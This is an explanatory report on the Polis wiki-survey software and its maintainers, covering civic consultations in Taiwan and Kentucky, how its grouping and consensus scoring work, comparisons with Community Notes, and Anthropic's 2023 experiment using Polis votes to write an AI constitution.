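# The Computational Democracy Project, Polis and public input to AI alignment

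## Who is behind Polis, and what have governments done with it?

Polis is open-source software for finding out what a large group thinks about a question. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. An algorithm sorts the voters into groups that voted alike and picks out the statements that all the groups support. A small nonprofit in Seattle, the Computational Democracy Project, maintains the software. Governments, political movements and newspapers have used it since the mid-2010s, most famously in Taiwan. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used it to collect principles for training a language model. Interest in using Polis to give the public a say over AI comes largely from its record in civic projects.

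A participant who opens a Polis conversation (the project's word for a single consultation) sees a card with one statement and can vote agree, disagree or pass. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Lodewijk Gelauff, 2026) illustrates the screen with a mock conversation about whether cats or dogs make the better pet. A card might contain the statement that dogs are more loyal, along with the number of statements left. After each vote, the next card appears. Participants can also use a box below the card to add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. They can stop voting at any time.

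Survey researchers call this design a wiki survey because respondents write part of the questionnaire, much as Wikipedia's readers write its articles. Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy, who set out the idea in 2015, said a wiki survey should accept as much or as little as each person wants to contribute, let respondents add to it, and adapt to the answers as they come in.

A wiki survey needs a convener, the person or body that sets up the conversation and writes the seed statements, which are already there when the first participants arrive. The convener also decides whether new statements appear at once or need approval first, and can remove them. As Gelauff points out, the convener effectively controls who hears about the conversation by choosing where to advertise it and when to send reminders.

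Polis participants cannot reply to one another. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, said the reason is that trolling is impossible without reply buttons and nobody can amplify outrage without retweet buttons (remarks at Japan's National Diet, October 2025, published on archive.tw, 2025). The claim about trolling is too strong, because participants can still submit abusive statements, which somebody has to catch. In 2024 the Computational Democracy Project connected Polis to Perspective, a Google tool that flags toxic text for human moderators, according to the project's tax filing, reproduced on the nonprofit-data site Siviq. The design does prevent quarrels in which one angry post draws another, but it also prevents participants from asking strangers what they meant.

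### The organisation

Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren started Polis in 2012, in the wake of the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests. The Computational Democracy Project, which describes itself as the non-profit continuation of Polis's open-source work, was formed in 2018. Its website and tax filings both give that year, though some accounts mistakenly say 2020. Some registers list the nonprofit as Math & Democracy.

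The Computational Democracy Project is a very small organisation with an erratic income. Its 2024 filing on Siviq reported six employees and revenue of $2,383,071, up from $64,494 the year before. Its spending barely changed, from $536,510 in 2023 to $548,914 in 2024, so in 2023 it spent about eight times what it took in. The 2024 revenue left it with net assets of about $2.1 million, enough for almost four years at that year's rate of spending. Megill, the executive director, earned $113,495 and sits on a three-person board with Jeremy Howard and Ted Suzman, who draw no salary from it.

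Nearly all of the 2024 money came from donations, including $122,555 in cryptocurrency, and the public version of the filing omits the donors' names. For earlier years, Cause IQ, another site that compiles nonprofit filings, lists grants of $650,000 through Fidelity's charitable fund and $250,000 through Vanguard's. Both funds pass on money for donors who may remain anonymous, so the original source of the largest known grants is not public either.

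The organisation runs the main Polis server, pol.is, which anyone can use for free. The Computational Democracy Project's *Designing Future Democracies* says the organisation also offers support and services to journalists, academic researchers and public servants. For 2024, however, the organisation reported no revenue from services. In that year's filing, it also reported that more than 600,000 people had cast over 15.8 million votes on pol.is, up from 250,000 people and 10 million votes two years earlier.

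Those totals leave out a good deal of use, because the licence lets others run the software themselves. Under the AGPL-3.0 licence, anyone may copy and change the Polis code, but those who offer a modified version over a network must also offer its users the source. The Digital Public Goods Alliance recognises Polis as a digital public good in its *Pol.is* entry, reviewed in January 2026. Several governments and public bodies have used versions of their own. Gelauff lists a Taiwanese version at polis.tw, one for the UK's Department for Education, and Voxit, which the Finnish innovation fund Sitra and the public company DigiFinland built for national use. Voxit has since moved to other code for its calculations. Programmers in Brazil rebuilt the method from scratch. A convener who distrusts the Seattle nonprofit can therefore work without it, and conveners could carry on if it closed. However,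 nobody keeps a complete list of Polis conversations, and the successes that reach the press may be a poor sample of the whole.

### Taiwan

The best-known of those successes grew out of the Sunflower Movement, which began in March 2014 when students occupied Taiwan's legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Volunteer programmers from a network called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") helped broadcast the protest. Later that year a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked the network for a platform where citizens and officials could discuss new laws together. The result was vTaiwan. Tang, then a g0v programmer, helped build it and joined the cabinet as digital minister in 2016, which gave the project an advocate in government as well as among the volunteers.

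Polis is one part of vTaiwan's process, which the reference site Longterm Wiki divides into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. In the proposal stage, people raise an issue and look for a ministry willing to take it on. In the opinion stage, anyone can vote and add statements on Polis over several weeks. Officials, companies, experts and citizens then hold meetings, with the Polis results as the agenda. Finally, the government turns what they agreed into a bill or a regulation, or declines to. So when a vTaiwan consultation leads to a new rule, the Polis votes are one cause among several, and the face-to-face bargaining may have mattered as much.

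The 2015 consultation on Uber illustrates these stages. (Some accounts date it to 2018, when Yu-Tang Hsiao and colleagues published a study of vTaiwan.) Uber had entered Taiwan using drivers without taxi licences, and taxi companies wanted it stopped. Voters on Polis soon formed two opinion groups, a larger one opposed to Uber and a smaller one in favour. A referendum on Uber would have ended there, but participants could keep adding statements, and some wrote ones they hoped would win votes from the other side, for instance about passenger safety and liability insurance. By the end, both groups supported a handful of proposals: fair rules for all operators, registration of private cars that carry passengers, and freedom for drivers to work for more than one fleet or platform.

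Tang took these points into talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and experts. In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that customers could book by app and that did not have to be painted yellow. This followed the direction of the statements most voters had agreed on, but the consultation could not make Uber accept those terms, and the conflict continued. Uber suspended its service early in 2017 because of heavy fines and came back two months later through licensed car-rental companies.

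Nearly every account of vTaiwan repeats the platform's own claim that 80% of the 26 national issues discussed there, including Uber, led to government action. That is about 21 issues, but "action" could mean a statute, a ministry's guideline or a further round of meetings. The figure also does not separate rules that the government adopted because of vTaiwan from those it would have adopted anyway. Most of the issues concerned the digital economy, where positions had not yet hardened and ministries wanted help. No law obliged the government to follow the results or even respond to them, which critics have long called the platform's main weakness. A government that chooses the questions and is free to ignore the answers can have a high success rate while giving up little control.

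vTaiwan's present organisers are careful about their own influence. Peter Jia Wei Cui, its program coordinator, told People Powered, a nonprofit that promotes participatory democracy, that the group has no concrete figures on how many policies its work has directly shaped, as People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* records. They look instead for indirect signs, such as an official who refers to one of their discussions or an agency that invites them to a consultation.

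According to the same account, vTaiwan was much smaller by 2025. It no longer had direct government support. Five to seven active volunteers ran the events, which drew about 50 people each, most of them aged 20 to 40 and well educated. In December 2024 the volunteers held a discussion of a new anti-fraud law that, in their view, gave the authorities too much power at the expense of human rights. They then put a proposal on Join, the government's participation platform, where it gathered enough support to require a follow-up meeting, planned for October 2025. They also took the results of a discussion of AI to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, and Cui says that some of this feedback appears in the commission's recommendations on a draft AI law. vTaiwan now resembles a place for civic experiments more than a channel into lawmaking, and researchers use it that way. *Bridging Voting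 and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) draws part of its field evidence from vTaiwan.

Join has lasted better as an institution than vTaiwan. A set of notes on archive.tw attributes this to administrative regulations that require every ministry to have participation officers, civil servants whose job includes involving the public in policy. vTaiwan depended on goodwill and a few well-placed people, and had no comparable regulations to sustain it when those people moved on.

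### Europe and Asia

Elsewhere, Polis has mostly been one part of a larger process or a tool for a single campaign. Aufstehen ("Stand Up"), a left-wing German movement, ran the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection. In 2018 it asked its early supporters what it should stand for, and 33,547 people took part. Austria's national climate assembly, the Klimarat, brought 84 citizens together over six weekends in 2022, while more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations meant to inform the assembly.

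The Computational Democracy Project's own description of its 2022 work, on Cause IQ, also lists a UN Development Programme conversation with 30,000 young people in Bhutan, Pakistan and Timor-Leste, where organisers offered free rides in electric tuk-tuks to anyone who would talk to the facilitator on board. In the UK, the government's Policy Lab ran ten national debates on Polis. In the Philippines, partners had trained officials from more than 100 local governments. These figures measure activity, not what any of these governments decided differently.

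### Bowling Green, 2018 and 2025

Bowling Green, a city in southern Kentucky, is a better test because it has held two large Polis conversations, seven years apart, with very different sponsors.

A newspaper, the *Bowling Green Daily News*, started the first in February 2018 with the American Assembly, a policy institute at Columbia University. They called it a virtual town hall, and residents reached it through a link on the paper's website. Sergent (2018) reported in *First-ever civic assembly gives residents chance to be heard* that the organisers had drawn up the opening statements with local elected officials and community leaders. The town hall used no language model; its only machine learning was Polis's grouping of voters.

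Over 11 days, 2,026 people voted and 403 of them wrote statements, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (2018). Only 2 or 3% of voters disagreed that the city needed better traffic flow or more competition among cable companies. Joe Karaganis of the American Assembly saw this as a sign of a common sense of community. He also observed that people mostly raised topics they already agreed on, which is a less flattering explanation of the result.

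Nearly 250 residents came to a town hall later that month, where the head of the municipal utilities company, the schools superintendent and others responded to the findings. Chattopadhyay, in *Civic Assembly gives citizens platform to discuss improving Bowling Green*, quotes two dissatisfied attendees, a man who had hoped to hear about jobs but heard about traffic instead, and a student who thought smoking was a bigger problem than traffic. A small workshop followed the next day. The newspaper's account of the final results, six months later, mentions no decision by the city or the county that came out of the exercise.

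*Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*, a case study by The Computational Democracy Project, says that residents found agreement despite politicians who tried to sow discord, and then used the results to hold their officials to account. It gives no example of either. The 2018 reporting is evidence against the claim that politicians sowed discord, since officials helped write the seed statements and the city manager publicly welcomed the project.

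In 2025 Warren County, which contains Bowling Green, wanted residents' views for its own planning. It expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to well over 200,000 by 2050, and its elected head, Doug Gorman, wanted a plan for the next 25 years. According to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*, Gorman told PBS that an ordinary town hall on such topics draws 23 people. Preparation took far longer than in 2018. Government Technology reports that it began when 100 community leaders met to set long-term goals, with help from a local strategy firm, Innovation Engine. Clergy, teachers and business owners then held meetings in living rooms across the county before the website opened, writes Lukensmeyer (2026) in *Democracy in Practice*. The website asked one open question: what did people want to see in their community over the next 25 years?

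| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days | 33 days |
| Participants | 2,026 | 7,890 |
| Share of population | about 3% of the city | about 5% of the county |
| Statements | 609 | 3,940 |
| Votes | 225,460 | 1,034,868 |
| Average votes per participant | 111 | 131 |
| Average votes per statement | 370 | 263 |

Participation in 2025 was nearer one in twenty residents than the one in ten that many reports give. The higher figure is correct only if one divides by the city's 76,000 or so residents, but the invitation went to the whole county, which has just under 150,000 according to NACo's *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*. Even the lower figure may be slightly high, since Polis identifies participants by a browser cookie and can count one person twice.

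Volunteers screened the statements and removed those that were off-topic, obscene or a repeat of an earlier one. Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the company's Gemini language model, then sorted the statements into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote summaries for the public report. The project team estimated that this saved 28 days of work, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*. The public report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, marks each AI-written summary with an asterisk and advises readers to verify its conclusions before basing decisions on them.

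The headline result was that 2,370 of the 3,940 statements won agreement from more than 80% of those who voted on them. But the average participant voted on about 3% of the statements, so a typical score of 80% reflects the views of a few hundred people, not all 7,890. A few hundred can be enough if they resemble the county. Lukensmeyer writes that they did, but the organisers stored no demographic data, so the Polis records can't be used to confirm this. Agreeing was also easy, because a resident could vote for better roads, more parks and a wider choice of restaurants without having to choose between them or pay for any, as a planner must.

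The second exercise stands out for what officials did next. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), volunteers in eight groups, which the county calls pillars, met monthly and turned the input into recommendations. Gorman presented draft conclusions in March 2026, and the finished vision document followed in April. It is now the basis for a new comprehensive plan, which guides land use and development, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). In its *Reflection on 2025*, the commission said it expects to complete that plan by the end of 2027, after further rounds of public input.

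It is harder to say how much the votes changed. The Bowling Green Daily News' *Gorman talks tech, entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that two of the main goals in the draft were a diversified, innovation-driven economy and the survival and growth of more small businesses. Most American counties would adopt both goals without consulting residents. The clearest sign of the votes' influence so far is the plan to redevelop the riverfront, which emerged as a priority in the conversation. Apolitical reports that the county sought federal money on that basis. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, also modelled a national project, "We the People", on the exercise, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*.

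## How does Polis find opinion groups and points of agreement?

Polis identifies both opinion groups and points of agreement from the votes alone. It does not use the wording of the statements, which is why the software worked in Traditional Chinese for vTaiwan without any changes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. It combines standard statistical techniques with some rules of thumb that the team developed from experience, and those rules affect the results more than most published accounts of Polis conversations indicate.

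### From votes to groups

Polis puts the votes into a table called the vote matrix, with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. In a large conversation, most of the cells are empty. In Bowling Green in 2025, for example, the average participant voted on about 3% of the statements. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement. It also leaves out most people who cast fewer than seven votes, a cut-off that Small and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. In the Uber conversation, close to 2,000 people took part and wrote nearly 200 statements, but 1,238 people and 98 statements remained after moderation and this cut-off.

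Each of those 98 statements is a separate dimension on which people can differ. Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce these to two, so that it can place every participant on a flat map. This technique finds the direction along which participants differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining difference. If people who think Uber is unsafe also tend to think it competes unfairly, both statements contribute to the same direction. The axes do not stand for any particular statement, as the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains, so somebody has to interpret them afterwards.

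In the Uber conversation, the map's first direction captured 22% of the variation in the votes and its second captured 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Some of that is noise. But people who differed only on a question that neither direction captured would appear close together, and Polis looks for groups on the map rather than in the full table of votes.

Filling the gaps with averages also pulls people who voted on only a few statements towards the centre of the map. To correct this, Polis multiplies each person's position by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far from the centre. With the 2025 Bowling Green averages of 131 votes on 3,940 statements, the factor would be about 5.5, so a small part of a person's opinions can determine where that person appears. Small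 and colleagues concede that the correction can move people too far out, because Polis tends to show the most revealing statements first.

Polis then groups participants using k-means clustering. The algorithm places a chosen number of centre points on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. To save computing time, Polis first makes 100 small clusters, then merges them into between two and five opinion groups. It tries each number of groups and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group. The display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row. Because the minimum is two, Polis shows separate groups even when the public has no real division.

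### Scoring the statements

Suppose Polis has found a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone has voted on two statements, X and Y.

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall agreement | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 72 agree (90%) | 4 agree (20%) | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement Y | 56 agree (70%) | 14 agree (70%) | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

X would win an ordinary poll, but Polis treats it as a statement that distinguishes the larger group. The software estimates how likely a member of a group is to agree with a statement, then divides that by the same estimate for everyone else. The ratio is about 3.9 for X and almost exactly 1 for Y. Polis then multiplies the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a lopsided result from a handful of votes does not outrank a more certain one. It uses the statements with the highest results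 to describe the group.

Polis finds points of agreement using group-informed consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups, as shown in the last column. Y ranks first because no group has a low rate of agreement with it. The actual calculation adds one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes in each group before dividing, which keeps a few early votes from producing rates of 0% or 100%. With that adjustment, X scores 0.20 and Y scores 0.47, so Y still ranks first.

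Multiplying the rates gives the group of 20 as much power over the result as the group of 80. Small and colleagues intend this to protect against the tyranny of the majority. Multiplying also gives a veto to any bloc, however small, that votes alike consistently enough to become a group. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, because the rate is agreements divided by all votes, including passes.

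The scores are easy to misread in other ways. The product shrinks as the number of groups grows. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so a fixed pass mark, such as the one Anthropic used in its experiment, is much stricter in a conversation with more groups. The adjustment for small numbers also gives a group an agreement rate of one half on any statement that nobody in the group has voted on. With two groups, a statement with no votes would score 0.25, which is more than X gets after 100 people have voted on it, so a convener needs to see the number of votes as well as the score.

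Whether a complaint divides or unites participants also depends on how tactfully its author phrases it. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

### Which statement comes next

Few people vote on everything, so the results also depend on which statements they see. Polis picks the next one by a weighted lottery called routing. Gelauff derived the weights from the source code in August 2026, and they match the formula that the Polis team published in 2021:

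priority = [ (1 − p) × (1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5)) ]²

Here *S* is the number of votes a statement has received, *a* is its estimated agreement rate and *p* is its estimated pass rate, both adjusted for small numbers as before. *E*, for extremity, is the statement's distance from the centre of the map, and it is large when votes on the statement help to separate people. The last term is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes and then approaches 1. A statement's chance of appearing next is its priority divided by the total priority of all statements the participant has not yet voted on.

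The formula strongly favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has an estimated agreement rate of 11/12, and one that everyone opposed has a rate of 1/12. If the two are equally extreme, the rest of the formula is the same for both, so the ratio between them is 11. The formula squares this ratio, which makes the popular statement 121 times as likely to come up. After 30 votes, it is 961 times as likely.

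This partly conflicts with the explanation in The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* that divisive statements are more likely to appear because they help sort people into groups. The extremity term does favor divisive statements. But a statement that splits voters evenly has only about a quarter of the priority of an equally extreme one that everybody supports, so it has to be much more extreme to reach the same priority.

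Early passes also have a lasting effect on a statement's priority. If the first three voters all pass, its priority falls to roughly an eightieth of the starting value, provided its extremity stays the same. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* describes passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, though it mentions a debate about whether this unfairly penalizes expert statements for using technical language.

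Polis had no weighted routing until January 2018, so the Uber conversation took place without it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance of appearing, so conveners got random selection instead of the adaptive survey that the documentation described. Gelauff sees the bug as a natural experiment. In the conversations Gelauff collected, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. A comparison with the months of the bug could show whether weighted routing contributes to that. Nobody has made this comparison yet, and there is little evidence that weighted routing improves or distorts the results.

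### What 119 conversations show

Gelauff found mentions of 293 Polis conversations, obtained usable data for 271 and analysed in detail the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a single clear voting period. Those 119 contain 6.9 million votes. They are not a random sample, because a conversation could be included only if its data were public and a web search could find them. One Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of the 119. The study is also observational, so it can show what happened in these conversations more reliably than why.

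Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 (74.6%) had two. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes, again allowing two to five groups, the number matched the reported one in only 70 of 112 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine, so the reported numbers don't reliably show that most publics fall into two camps.

The discrepancy arises because Polis updates the map and the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous result, which is much faster than starting from scratch. The final grouping therefore depends partly on the order in which votes and moderators' decisions came in. The published data leave out the intermediate steps, so outsiders cannot reproduce the reported groups. Gelauff does not argue that the recalculated groups are better than the reported ones. Both are defensible summaries of the same votes, which weakens any claim that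 one of them is a discovery about the public.

When a participant submits a statement, Polis automatically records that person as agreeing with it. Gelauff estimated participants' real views of their own statements from their votes on other statements and from how other people voted on both. This was possible for 6,980 participant statements, and Gelauff predicted that the author disagreed with 18.5% of them, though some of those authors surely did agree with what they had written. The automatic vote can matter when a statement has only five votes, but hardly matters when it has 300.

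The largest gap is in coverage. Gelauff distinguishes exhaustible conversations, where people tend to get through most of the statements, from open-ended ones, where new statements keep coming. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in exhaustible conversations and 15% in open-ended ones. Both figures rest on an estimate of what was available when each person arrived. People put in similar effort in both kinds, spending just under four minutes and casting 33 votes in exhaustible conversations and 27 in open-ended ones. Only about one in twelve came back for another session, so most people never saw the statements written after they left.

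Open-ended conversations let the public set more of the agenda, which is the point of a wiki survey, but most of the table Polis uses to form groups is then filled in with averages. Exhaustible conversations give fuller data, but only about a list of statements that the convener has kept short. Conveners have plenty of influence in either case. They wrote a median of 23 statements before opening and rejected close to half of the statements participants submitted.

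A report that says a public "consists of" two groups therefore claims too much. The groups describe how certain people voted on certain statements, after one particular sequence of calculations. Broad agreement depends less on how the algorithm draws the groups. If everyone has voted on a statement and 95% support it, then any group that makes up at least a fifth of the voters must support it by at least 75%. With 80% support there is no such guarantee, because the dissenters could make up an entire group. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes, and a sensible check would be whether the main points of agreement remain with three or four groups instead of two.

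The Polis team does not appear to have replied publicly to Gelauff. It had acknowledged some of the same weaknesses five years earlier, when Small and colleagues called their treatment of missing votes and their routing "somewhat ad hoc" and warned that results are sensitive to the order in which people arrive. The project's guide for conveners also discusses the danger of "engineering false consensus" in a section on the project's values.

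### Community Notes

Group-informed consensus is an early example of bridging-based ranking, which ranks content by its support among people who usually disagree, instead of by total support or engagement. The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on the social network X, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm selects which notes the public sees.

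Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the scoring. Like Polis, it starts from a table with many gaps, here of raters and notes. It uses matrix factorisation, which explains a large table by means of a few numbers for each row and column. In words, the model is:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

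The algorithm adjusts all these numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. It estimates viewpoints from who has agreed with whom before, without any data on who is on the left or the right.

A simplified case shows how this rewards bridging. Suppose the average and the leniency add up to 0.5 for every rater, and that half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half −1. If only the +1 raters find a note helpful, a note viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of zero fit the ratings exactly, giving 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the +1 raters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the others. If both sides find a note helpful, no note viewpoint can fit both sides' ratings on its own, so the note's helpfulness has to rise to 0.5. X publishes a note when its helpfulness reaches 0.40, which was still the threshold in the version that *Algorithmic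 Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes. The real model also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so a note's helpfulness rises only with support that shared viewpoints don't account for.

The developers of Polis and Community Notes give different accounts of how much Community Notes drew on Polis. Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square*, wrote that Birdwatch, as Community Notes was then called, "builds on Polis' algorithms, methods and concepts", and proposed that Twitter extend it into a system for mapping public opinion. Wojcik and colleagues cite Polis as one of a few earlier applications of the idea, but stress that their own method does not use its clusters. In the 2024 interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall trying many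 algorithms, including variants of the one Google used to rank web pages, and keeping the one that did best in their tests. They do not mention Polis. On this evidence, Twitter's researchers knew of Polis as a precedent, but the claim that they built on its algorithms goes too far. The methods are still related, because Polis uses principal component analysis, which is a form of matrix factorisation, the technique Community Notes uses.

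Polis and Community Notes differ mainly in what they do after compressing the table. Polis divides people into groups, so a person near the middle of the map belongs wholly to one group, and a small shift can move that person's votes from one group's factor in the multiplication to another's. Community Notes leaves everyone at a point on a continuous scale, so it doesn't need to choose a number of groups, and its scores do not shrink when a group splits. It also corrects for lenient raters, whereas in Polis a group of people who agree with nearly everything raises the score of every statement.

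Groups also have advantages, because a convener can describe them, show which statements set them apart and invite people from each to a meeting, as vTaiwan did with taxi drivers and Uber's supporters. Polis can also find a third or fourth group. Community Notes places everyone on a single line, where a minority that differs from both main camps on some other question doesn't appear as a separate group. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses one dimension to avoid mistaking noise for patterns.

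Twitter also tested its method by surveying users in December 2021. Wojcik and colleagues report that Republicans rated the notes chosen by matrix factorisation about ten percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points. Before the final calculation, the system discarded raters whose early ratings too often differed from the provisional verdict, as well as raters who had written poorly received notes. These filters removed about half of all raters. That may be reasonable for choosing which notes to publish, but it would be hard to defend in a public consultation, because a government that wants to know what its citizens think cannot exclude those who keep disagreeing with the result.

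## What happened when Polis was used to write principles for an AI model?

Anthropic's 2023 experiment with Polis used a training method the company already had. The method works from a written list of rules, so the public's votes on those rules could affect a model's behaviour fairly directly.

### Constitutional AI

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour by paying people to compare pairs of its answers, then training it to give the kind of answer those people prefer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of those human judgements with a written list of principles called a constitution. A model produces two answers to each prompt in a large collection, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a given principle. Developers use these choices to train a preference model that scores answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that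 score well.

Anthropic's employees had chosen the 58 principles then in use for Claude, drawing on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other sources. In an October 2023 blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company admitted that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting a model's values. To try an alternative, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang had founded that year to bring the public into decisions about technology. The 2024 paper *Collective Constitutional AI*, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment in full.

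Anthropic and CIP chose Polis mainly because they knew it. CIP had used it before, and Anthropic had worked with the Polis team on adding language models to the software. Some of the researchers preferred All Our Ideas, another wiki-survey tool, and the team built a prototype with it but abandoned the prototype just before the launch. The experiment therefore can't show that Polis does this job better than its competitors.

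### Who voted, and on what

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. The team admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people had submitted off-topic or meaningless text. Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it, so the sample probably leaned towards Americans who were already interested in AI.

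Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one, which standard Polis does not require. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Anthropic and CIP give an average of 34, which seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.) They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Even if every vote was on one of those 275, participants filled only 14% of the vote matrix, about as much as in the open-ended conversations that Gelauff studied. Polis found two opinion groups from these sparse votes.

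CIP moderated alone, using criteria fixed in advance, and removed about three quarters of the statements, compared with about half in the typical conversation Gelauff studied. Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, but some were clear requests, such as for AI to report illegal activity or for people with criminal records to be denied access to it. The team explains that a constitution can only influence what a model writes, and this model had no means of reporting anyone. That is a good reason to leave the reporting request out of the training but a weaker one to remove it from the vote, since Anthropic could have learned how many people wanted it and treated the result as advice.

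The team also wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that these made a material difference, because participants added so many of their own. But a comparison of the published lists shows that at least nine of the 75 principles in the final public constitution closely follow seed statements. Five of those nine come from seeds based on Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers introduced some of the overlap between the two constitutions themselves. One of the five, about human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, appears in Anthropic's blog post as an example of the public list resembling the company's own. Participants did vote for these statements and could have rejected them. The seed statement that AI should obey the user, for instance, did not make the final list.

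### From votes to principles

The team ranked the remaining statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies all the groups' agreement rates. It counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took public statements from the top of the ranking until they contained the same number. This produced a cut-off of 0.723. If both groups agreed with a statement at the same rate, that rate had to be about 85% for the statement to be included. The median statement scored 0.70, equivalent to about 84% agreement in both groups, and so fell below the cut-off.

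Huang and colleagues reply that there was no single correct cut-off, and that a list about as long and dense as Anthropic's was less likely to cause problems in training. Both points are reasonable, but the length of Anthropic's list still determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is not quite right, because the smaller group could keep a statement off the list by withholding its support. The rule is much better at keeping out what a large minority dislikes than at including what a small minority needs. It also removes the questions on which people disagree. The team had tagged eight of its seed statements as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, historical injustice and individual liberty, and seven of the eight have no clear counterpart in the final constitution.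 A chatbot still has to answer questions about such subjects, but the public constitution gave the model only general principles for doing so, such as being balanced. The researchers acknowledge that they also did not ask participants how to weigh conflicting principles and left such trade-offs to the model.

The principle on disability shows how participants' words became a training instruction. One submitted statement read "AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities." Two others were about making AI accessible to disabled people and understanding of them. Three researchers independently looked for duplicates, settled their differences, and merged the three statements into one. They then reworded it as an instruction to choose the response that was "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The words barely changed,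 but their practical meaning narrowed. Accessibility might mean that a product works with a screen reader, but the grader could only judge the text of two answers.

Other edits changed the statements more. For example, "Never sexually harass" became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which replaces a ban with a comparison that depends on how users see the response. Anthropic had considered inserting each statement unaltered into a standard sentence, but kept to the style it knew would work.

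Merging statements also hid how often people had raised an idea. For example, ten statements about objectivity became four. The team merged statements to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions, but Anthropic writes that it is not sure it made the right trade-off. The team also did not weight the principles by importance. The final list includes principles to choose the response that is "more convenient", the one with "the least jealousy towards humans" and the one less likely to threaten humanity.

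### Two constitutions, two models

The researchers estimated that the two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution contained more about objectivity, balance and accessibility, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. It had no equivalent of Anthropic's principles against giving the impression of medical expertise or saying things unsuitable for children.

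It also had no equivalent of four Anthropic principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies, plausibly because only Americans were asked about a product that people use in many countries. Huang and colleagues say they chose the US partly because several of them lived there and knew it well. They don't claim that the principles represent anyone else, and they recommend repeating the process in other countries.

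Anthropic then trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time, using the same data, settings and random seeds so that only the constitution differed. Human raters compared the models' answers, and the team converted their choices into Elo scores. In this rating system, borrowed from chess, a larger gap between two models means that raters chose the higher-scoring one more often.

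| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
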